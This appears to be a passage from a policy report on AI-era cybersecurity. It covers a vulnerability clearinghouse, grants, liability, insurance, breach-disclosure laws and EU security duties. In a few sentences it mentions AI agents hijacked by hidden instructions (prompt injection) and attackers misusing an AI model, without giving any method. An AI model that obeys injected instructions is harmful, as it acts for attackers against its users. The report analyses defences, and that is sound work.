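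CISA still pays for the programme, and officials said early in 2026 that there would be no second funding gap when the extension ended in March. After the scare, some members of the board set up a foundation to seek other funding. The European Union opened its own database of flaws in May 2025. A second database is a useful backup, but the confusion over names could return if several bodies number flaws independently. It would be safer for several governments and large software companies to pay into one fund, with enough in reserve to run the catalogue for a year or two if one of them withdrew.

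### The June 2026 order

AI can now find software flaws much faster than people can sort through them. President Trump responded on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Another Wiley alert, *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2026), gives the order's deadlines.

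| Instruction | Deadline | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Form a clearinghouse for software flaws, led by the Treasury | 2 July | Launched in mid-July as Gold Eagle |
| Find out whether existing grant programmes have money for AI tools that detect flaws | 2 July | The July launch announcement mentions no grants |
| Issue directives and guidance, including on access to security tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities | 2 July | CISA issued a directive telling federal agencies to fix the riskiest flaws first |
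| Design a voluntary framework for early access to advanced models | 1 August | Not public by 14 July |

Under the early-access framework, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be covered, based partly on classified tests. The developer can let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it. The developer and the government choose those partners together. A bank or power company chosen as a partner could use the model to find flaws in its own systems before attackers have a similar model.

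The framework is voluntary, but developers have strong reasons to join. Gold (2026) notes in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that the government had already used export controls, since lifted, to restrict one Anthropic release and had asked OpenAI to limit another. A developer may prefer 30 days of testing to a sudden ban.

The order provides no new money. Its instructions are "subject to the availability of appropriations", and the White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle uses the government's existing authorities and resources. The budget office only had to determine whether grant money was available, so it could have complied by reporting that there was none. The order also directs any available grant money to tools that detect flaws, although flaws are already being found faster than they are fixed.

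### What Gold Eagle can and can't do

Gold Eagle's software collects flaws found by AI, checks them and removes duplicates. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, reports that meet CISA's standards become cases in VINCE, an older system for telling vendors about flaws before they become public. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs VINCE. A White House official told Gold that a team of government and industry engineers would then decide which flaws to fix first and help fix them.

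This last step could be the most valuable because it would provide the skilled labour that many open-source projects lack. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that a clearinghouse could be very useful if it checked reports before they reached maintainers and sent fixes to everyone affected. The government may also know which industries foreign spies and criminals plan to attack next, which would help a utility decide what to patch first.

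Moussouris doubts that the institute has enough analysts. If they could check 200 reports a week and 300 arrived, 2,600 would be waiting after six months, and a new one would take 13 weeks to reach the front of the queue. Attackers don't wait that long. The security company Mandiant said in March that working attacks appeared on average seven days before the patch.

Participation is voluntary, and most researchers will probably keep reporting flaws directly to the software's vendor or maintainer. In FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026), Senator Mark Warner argues that a purely voluntary system puts the banks and national security at risk. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, replies that the order balances innovation and safety well. For the clearinghouse, Warner's concern matters most if the companies that stay out are the least careful.

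Some critics don't think the clearinghouse is necessary. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security company Corridor, says the private sector is already doing the job well. The Linux Foundation, the software company Chainguard, and IBM with Red Hat have started similar projects. If Gold Eagle only handles reports that these projects would have handled anyway, it adds little. Stamos and the heads of the industry projects have a commercial interest in this argument, but Noah Ringler, a former homeland security official, also asks why the government didn't give more resources to existing bodies.

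A central store of unfixed flaws is also an attractive target. An intruder might learn of more flaws there in a day than most criminal gangs could find in a year. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* reports that an intruder gained access to systems at the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network late in 2026. That breach has no reported connection to Gold Eagle, but it gives companies less reason to trust the department with their secrets.

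Companies also need to know what protection they have when they share. Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* recommends checking whether the 2015 Act covers their participation in Gold Eagle. Even if it does, the protection could lapse again. Wiley suggests that participants could agree terms with the government to cover any gaps in the Act. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) advises companies to consider whether a report could breach customer contracts or give regulators information to use against them.

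The White House said in July that Gold Eagle had begun to receive reports, but it didn't say how many and declined to name the companies involved. Moussouris wants the government to record a baseline now, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped". The government could compare how long flaws take to be patched, and how long the patches take to reach users' computers, inside and outside the programme. Counting only reports would reward the clearinghouse for collecting more of them, even if the flaws went unfixed.

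Gold Eagle deals mainly with flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. The AI information-sharing centre that the government proposed in July 2025 was supposed to spread warnings about threats to AI systems. Neither the June order nor the launch announcement mentions that centre, and Gold Eagle doesn't replace it because the two cover different threats. If a hidden instruction hijacked a bank's AI agent, for example, the proposed centre would be a better place to report it.

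### Organisations that can't act on a warning

On 6 March 2017, the developers of Apache Struts, a widely used piece of web software, announced a serious flaw in it. The Department of Homeland Security alerted Equifax, which holds credit records on most American adults, and Equifax passed the alert around internally. The warning system worked, and staff patched most of the affected systems within days. But Equifax had no complete list of the software it was running, so they missed one old web application. Attackers got in through it on 13 May, went unnoticed for 76 days and took the records of about 148 million people.

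Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, use this story to illustrate what they call trailing-edge organisations, which rely on old software, have few security staff and install patches late. Equifax was large and had a security department, so size alone doesn't keep an organisation out of this group. Murphy and Stone cite British government figures showing that only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40 per cent used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password.

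Many of these organisations have escaped serious attacks because skilled attackers were scarce. An attack is worth launching only if the chance of success multiplied by the likely takings exceeds the cost. Suppose a criminal has a 5 per cent chance of getting $40,000 from a small manufacturer. The expected return is $2,000, so an attack that takes $5,000 of skilled labour would lose money on average. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the same criminal can profitably attack any company that would yield more than $10,000 if the attack succeeded, assuming the same 5 per cent chance.

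Murphy and Stone expect AI to lower this cost, allow less skilled people to launch attacks, and make attackers harder to identify. They also expect it to shorten the time between when a flaw is announced and the first attack that uses it. A company that catches up with today's best patching times may therefore still be too slow. They think most trailing-edge organisations will spend more only after suffering serious damage.

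Much of that damage will fall on others. The WannaCry attack of 2017 spread through computers whose owners had not installed a patch Microsoft had released two months earlier. It did more than $4 billion of damage, though the attackers collected only about $250,000.

The argument depends on two assumptions that Murphy and Stone don't examine in detail: that AI will keep improving and that criminals will be able to get models willing to help them. The British figures may also overstate the danger, because a company with no patching policy might still use phones and online software that update themselves. Murphy and Stone acknowledge that customers of large technology companies benefit from those companies' security spending. The organisations most at risk are probably those with their own old or custom-built systems, such as hospitals, factories and local governments.

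These organisations need services that work even if nobody reads an alert. For example, a town with no security staff could route its internet traffic through a shared service that blocks known malicious sites. An emailed list of the same sites would protect the town only if someone knew how to use it.

### Grants for local governments

In 2021, the US Congress created the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, with $1 billion over four years. States must pass at least 80 per cent of the money to local governments and spend at least 25 per cent in rural areas. The design is a fair test of whether public money can reach weak organisations, because the funding doesn't depend on how well a town writes grant applications.

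GAO reported in 2025 that 33 states and territories had received about $172 million by August 2024 for 839 projects, an average of about $205,000 per project. The projects included new equipment, outside specialists and two-factor authentication, basic protections that trailing-edge organisations lack. But nearly three years after the law passed, most of the $1 billion had not reached a project. Like the studies of research grants, GAO's count of projects doesn't show whether they prevented any attacks.

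The United States has about 90,000 local governments, including school districts and water boards. If they shared the local 80 per cent equally, each would get about $2,200 a year, which is too little to hire anyone. But 500 towns that pooled their shares would have $1.1 million a year, enough to hire seven or eight specialists to serve them all.

The grant rules made this harder in two ways. First, the states' share of the cost rose from 10 per cent in the first year to 40 per cent in the fourth, so that they would gradually take over the funding. A poor rural county may be unable to do so, and if a project ends when the grant does, the county can be left with equipment nobody maintains. Second, in 2025 the government barred states from using the grants to pay for membership of the information-sharing centre for state and local governments, an established shared service that lost its federal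 funding the same year.

### Britain's £90 million

Britain is trying to reach businesses with weak security through their customers. In April 2026, the UK Government announced £90 million over three years for cyber resilience, including help for small and medium-sized companies, through existing schemes. It also invited large companies to sign a voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge. Signatories make their boards responsible for security, join a free service that warns organisations of possible attacks on their networks, and require their suppliers to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate.

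If the government spent the full £30 million a year on basic certificates at £350 each, it could pay for about 86,000, enough for only about one in 16 of Britain's 1.4 million employers. The pledge could reach as many at almost no public cost. Ministers wrote to the leaders of more than 180 large companies, and if 180 of them each brought in 500 suppliers that would not otherwise have sought a certificate, 90,000 suppliers would gain one. The true number will be lower if the companies share suppliers, or if those that sign already required certificates. Small suppliers would have to pay for their certificates, so some of the £90 million might be best spent on helping them.

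Britain also plans national AI-powered defences, with the proposed name National Cyber Shield. In *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, Jarvis (2026) asked frontier AI companies to help the government build systems that would find and fix flaws in the country's most critical networks without waiting for a person. He said ordinary commercial products would not be enough, but gave no budget or completion date.

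Such systems would avoid Equifax's problem because they wouldn't depend on each organisation to read a warning and find every affected machine. But they would protect critical networks first, so a small manufacturer might not benefit for years. Operators would also have to let somebody else's AI change their software. A hospital may reasonably refuse if a bad patch could shut down its scanners during the day, unless the government has settled beforehand who would pay for the damage.

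## Would liability, insurance or regulation do more than public money?

A law that makes companies pay for the harm they cause could raise security spending as much as a subsidy does, at far less public cost. In the Gordon-Loeb example, a 75 per cent subsidy raised the company's security spending to the best level, $1.165 million, and cost taxpayers $874,000. If the company instead had to compensate outsiders for the $30 million they would lose in a successful attack, it would choose to spend the same $1.165 million, and taxpayers would pay for little more than the courts.

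Officials wouldn't have to pick projects or guess what a company would have spent anyway. The law would also reach companies that never apply for grants, and each could look for its cheapest way to prevent harm. Sometimes that means withdrawing a risky product, which a security subsidy gives a company no reason to do.

### Four kinds of rule

Liability lets victims claim compensation after an attack, so a company that expects to pay has a reason to prevent attacks. Under a negligence rule, victims must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability the company pays even if it took reasonable care.

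Compulsory insurance requires a company to hold cover before it operates. The company then pays for its risk through a yearly premium, even if no attack happens.

A security duty requires companies to take certain precautions in advance or be fined. It can work where victims would never find out who harmed them. A disclosure duty only requires a company to report what went wrong, and relies on customers, investors, regulators or courts to react.

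### Who pays after an attack now

*Who Pays?*, Surnow's article for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains that American lawsuits over cyberattacks usually target the company the attackers broke into. Equifax, for example, agreed to legal settlements of $575–700 million after its 2017 breach and had to spend at least another $1 billion on better security. Liability can therefore force a company to invest in security, though in this case it did so only after the damage was done.

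Software suppliers have mostly escaped liability. SolarWinds was not liable for the 2020 attack that spread through its software, and it is still unclear whether AI developers are liable when criminals misuse their models. Surnow notes that Anthropic faced no repercussions after attackers used Claude for espionage in 2025.

This often leaves the cost with organisations that can do little to prevent an attack. Surnow expects AI-powered attacks to hurt small and foreign companies most, because large American ones have better defences and better access to the most capable models. Even after Anthropic widened access to Mythos, only about 200 organisations had it, mostly multinationals. Surnow bases this prediction on who has access and money, not on a count of actual losses, but it is reasonable.

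Surnow wants the government to decide whether software suppliers are liable for insecure products, as car makers are for unsafe cars. Suppose 10,000 small firms use a program with a serious flaw. Protecting themselves would cost $200 each, or $2 million in total, while the supplier might be able to fix the flaw for $50,000. Making the supplier liable would then be much cheaper than making every customer take precautions.

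Moving liability between a supplier and its customers doesn't always improve security. In Tsoy's model of AI providers and travel agencies, it changed only the fees. But a stranger who receives a malicious link from a hijacked AI agent has no contract with the supplier or its customer. If nobody has to compensate that stranger now, new liability would add an incentive to secure the agent.

Victims often can't tell which company's failure harmed them. Someone whose identity is stolen, for example, may have given the same details to 50 companies. Liability can still help even if it applies in only some cases. If the company in the example expected to pay for half of the outsiders' losses, it would spend $900,000, which closes 58 per cent of the gap between what it would spend without liability and the best level. If victims could almost never trace the harm, its spending would barely change.

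It is also harder to hold a developer liable when a criminal misuses its AI model, because the criminal chose to do the harm. Surnow compares AI developers with gun makers, which American law generally protects from liability for shootings unless they knowingly break the rules on sales. By that logic, clear rules on who may use a dangerous model would also give courts a standard for deciding when its developer is at fault.

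### What breach-disclosure laws achieved

Disclosure laws have been studied the longest. California was the first American state to require companies to notify people whose personal data they had lost, and 45 states had such laws by the end of 2009. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimates that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by an average of 6.1 per cent.

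Romanosky and colleagues used half-yearly data from 2002 to 2009 on complaints from every state to the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers. States adopted their laws at different times, so they could check whether complaints fell in states with a new law relative to the others. They allowed for each state's usual level of identity theft, national trends, and changes in income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud. In a draft of the paper, they also found no sign that states with more identity theft had passed laws sooner, which would have distorted the comparison.

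The 6.1 per cent figure comes from complaints about all identity theft, not only theft caused by breaches, and the Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016) describes the result as a fall in identity theft generally. If breaches had caused 35 per cent of all identity theft, the highest share the researchers cite, a 6.1 per cent fall in the total would mean that theft caused by breaches fell by about 17 per cent.

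The estimate also depends on the period studied. Schneier reports in *State Data Breach Notification Laws* that an earlier version, which used data only up to 2007, found a reduction of just 2 per cent.

Breach notification laws can reduce identity theft without making companies more secure, because people who receive a warning can freeze their credit or close an account. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* looked at breaches directly and found no decrease in their number or size. That result isn't conclusive either because, as Romanosky and colleagues point out, disclosure laws reveal breaches that companies would otherwise have kept secret, and the extra reports could hide a real improvement.

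Supporters of these laws expected companies to improve their security for fear of losing customers. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested this with a breach at Home Depot, an American chain of home improvement stores, in which criminals stole 56 million card numbers. The breach affected every store, so the researchers compared 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, the chain's main rival, with 114 that were farther away. Angry customers could easily switch only in the first group.

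Over the 11 weeks from the disclosure, sales at the stores near a Lowe's did not fall relative to the others. Sales varied so much that a relative drop of about 16 per cent is still possible, but the figures for customer visits are more precise and make a drop of more than 5 per cent unlikely. Customers may have known that their banks would refund any fraud. A bank choosing an AI supplier has more at stake than a shopper buying paint, so this result may not apply to large business customers.

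The effect of a breach disclosure law seems to depend on its provisions. Kesari (2024) compared different provisions, and Public Citizen reproduces the main figures. Requiring companies to notify state regulators reduced reports of identity theft by about 10 per cent, while basic disclosure and a right for victims to sue had small effects. Requiring notices even for low-risk breaches increased identity theft reports by 4 per cent, perhaps because people stopped reading the notices.

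For AI security, this suggests sending reports of hijacked agents and stolen model weights to a body that can investigate them. Companies would also need a reason to look for attacks, because a company that never discovers a breach has nothing to disclose.

### Do insurers make their clients more secure?

Insurance can weaken the incentive to take care, a problem economists call moral hazard. Without extra security, the company in the example expects to lose $4 million of its own money. If it bought full cover at a fixed price, it would have no reason to spend anything on security. If the insurer could see the company's precautions and charged exactly the expected loss, spending $532,000 on security would cut the premium from $4 million to about $632,000, and the company would take as much care as it would without insurance.

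Real insurers have only partly managed this. The Geneva Association (2026), the insurance industry's own research body, says cyber insurers influence their clients' security. It cites a study in which 92 per cent of the potentially covered losses that clients reported fell within their policies. This is evidence that the policies are worth having, but not that they prevent attacks. Even the Geneva Association calls cyber insurance a "still under-realised" way of improving behaviour.

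The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) is less favourable, finding that most policies encourage clients to manage the consequences of attacks rather than prevent them. Most of the largest American companies have cyber insurance, but many small businesses and local governments don't.

Infosecurity Magazine's *The State of Cyber Insurance 2025* reports that insurers required more proof of security from buyers even as premiums fell. According to Cybersecurity Dive, disputes over claims are often about whether the client used two-factor authentication. A company that fears losing its payout therefore has a reason to use it everywhere.

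Premiums themselves are probably too low to change much. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts typical cyber premiums at 0.05 to 0.5 per cent of the maximum payout, so a company with $10 million of cover would pay $5,000–50,000 a year. Even if better security halved its premium, the company would save at most $25,000 a year, which wouldn't pay for one security specialist.

Insurers have been better at pricing the market as a whole than at distinguishing careful clients from careless ones. In 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, claims amounted to only about 32 per cent of American cyber insurance premiums. Trout also cites research suggesting that insurers sometimes reduce lawsuits rather than harm by hiring lawyers who help clients keep damaging information private after a breach.

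### Insuring frontier AI companies

Trout mainly examines whether insurers could act as private regulators of frontier AI companies. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance but did not fund the research.

Insurance would help most where a company couldn't pay for the harm it caused. Suppose the company in the example had only $12 million. An attack would cost the company itself $10 million, leaving at most $2 million to cover outsiders' $30 million in losses. Full liability would then raise its security spending only from $532,000 to about $593,000, because bankruptcy would limit its losses. If the law required insurance for the full $30 million and the premium reflected the risk, the company would have to take the rest of the harm into account.

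Trout expects insurers to reduce risk most when they cover a few large clients against rare disasters that hurt people other than customers. A big policy justifies the cost of inspections, and an insurer that dominates its market keeps most of the benefit of its safety research. Specialised insurers do better than general ones, and mutual insurers, which their clients own, do best.

Nuclear power is Trout's best example. American nuclear insurers inspect plants and charge more for riskier ones. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected one serious accident in every 400 years of reactor operation, while an official report had estimated one in every 20,000. Later accident data were closer to the insurers' figure.

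Insurers do worse with many small clients, rapidly changing technology, and harm that appears decades later. They also do worse under negligence rules. Courts often judge a company's care by what is normal in its industry, so an insurer that covers a whole industry may prefer to keep standards low. Trout therefore favours strict liability with clear rules about who pays.

Deliberate attacks seriously limit what insurance can do for AI security. Attackers can't insure themselves against the harm they intend to do, so insurance can't make them more careful. It can still influence a developer whose weak security lets attackers in, but attackers will change their methods as defences improve, so past losses are a poor guide to future ones.

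Trout warns against requiring many companies to carry perhaps $100 million of cover each. Insurers would exclude the worst disasters if the law let them, and the biggest developers would use their own insurance subsidiaries, which would have little reason to challenge them. A better rule would apply only to a few frontier developers, require at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes such as the failure of critical infrastructure, and bar them from insuring through their own subsidiaries.

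Insurers probably wouldn't offer that much cover by themselves, so Trout would encourage developers to set up a mutual and threaten to make insurers form a joint pool if they refused. If the premium were 10 per cent of the $2 billion cover, each developer would pay $200 million a year, about 1 per cent of Anthropic's research and development spending at its rate in the first half of 2026.

Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. An insurance requirement therefore can't replace precautions where the worst attack could cost hundreds of billions.

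It can't replace public research either. Trout calls public grants "essential" for new safety methods that rivals could copy. A single insurer for the whole industry would capture more of the benefit of these methods than any one developer, but Trout doesn't expect it to pay for research into speculative ways of building AI unrelated to its clients' current products.

### Europe's security duties

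The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in Europe, from routers to office programs. It became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that will assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Duty to report flaws that attackers are using, and serious incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties, including secure design and security updates |

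In December 2026, manufacturers have to report but do not yet have to meet the design rules. A manufacturer that learns attackers are using a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours. From December 2027, manufacturers must also sell products without known exploitable flaws, make the default settings secure, and normally provide security updates for at least five years. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide sales, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.25 billion.

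The Act could also help the volunteers who maintain open-source software, because a manufacturer that fixes a flaw in an open-source component will have to share the fix with its maintainers. Private engineers would then be doing work that Project Glasswing mostly left to volunteers.

Critics of security duties say that companies will produce paperwork instead of protection. Government purchasing offers some support for this view, since products that passed the Common Criteria did no better under attack. The risk is real under the Act because most manufacturers will assess their own products. However, some of the Act's duties are hard to satisfy with paperwork alone. For example, a regulator can easily check whether a manufacturer released an update. The Act also covers products that only private customers buy, which the Pentagon's purchasing rules never did.

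Fixed compliance costs burden small companies most, as they did under FedRAMP, but the Act makes some allowances. Small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, and volunteers who don't sell their software are exempt. A government could also pay for shared testing tools. Exempting small companies from everything would be a mistake, because a tiny company's software may run in thousands of hospitals.

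The Act covers AI software sold as a product but mostly excludes services that people use only through a website, so much of the use of frontier models falls outside it. It is too early to know whether the Act reduces attacks.

### Audits and voluntary promises

American states have begun to turn to outside auditors. Illinois has an AI audit law, and California passed laws on independent AI auditors in 2026. A developer could pay for an audit and ignore it unless a bad result led to a fine, a lost customer, a higher insurance premium or some other reason to spend on security.

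An insurer has more reason to examine a developer closely than an auditor the developer chose and paid, because the insurer loses money if it misses a problem. Trout notes that several insurers already sell cover for ordinary failures of AI products, and doubts that the government needs to intervene in that part of the market.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on what it calls super intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to "self-police". The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that expected to save $50 million by doing less would mainly risk its reputation and its relations with the government.

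The accord could still affect liability. If six leading companies use outside auditors, a seventh that doesn't will find it harder to persuade a court that it took reasonable care. Weak audits could instead help a company avoid liability, because it could cite them as proof that it did what everyone else does.

### Which tool for which failure

| Why there is too little security | Most suitable tool | What limits it |
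|---|---|---|
| Losses fall on other people | Liability | Victims must be able to trace the harm |
| Losses exceed what the company owns | Compulsory insurance and security duties | Insurers can't cover the largest disasters |
| Victims can't trace the harm | Security duties and reports to regulators | Companies may comply only on paper |
| Buyers can't judge security | Independent audits and disclosure | Someone must develop reliable tests |
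| Rivals can copy research | Public grants and prizes | Public money may replace private money |
| Users lack money or staff | Shared services and subsidies | They need steady funding |

Liability and security duties suit problems that companies know how to fix, such as SQL injection. For prompt injection, liability would still make companies limit what their agents can do or keep those agents away from sensitive data, but it wouldn't lead any one company to pay for a solution that all its rivals could use.

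The Gordon-Loeb example shows why a government might want both liability and public research. Either full liability or research that made each security dollar four times as effective would halve the 6.3 per cent chance of a successful attack. Together they would cut it to 1.6 per cent, and the company would spend about $607,000 on security, roughly half of what it would spend under liability alone.
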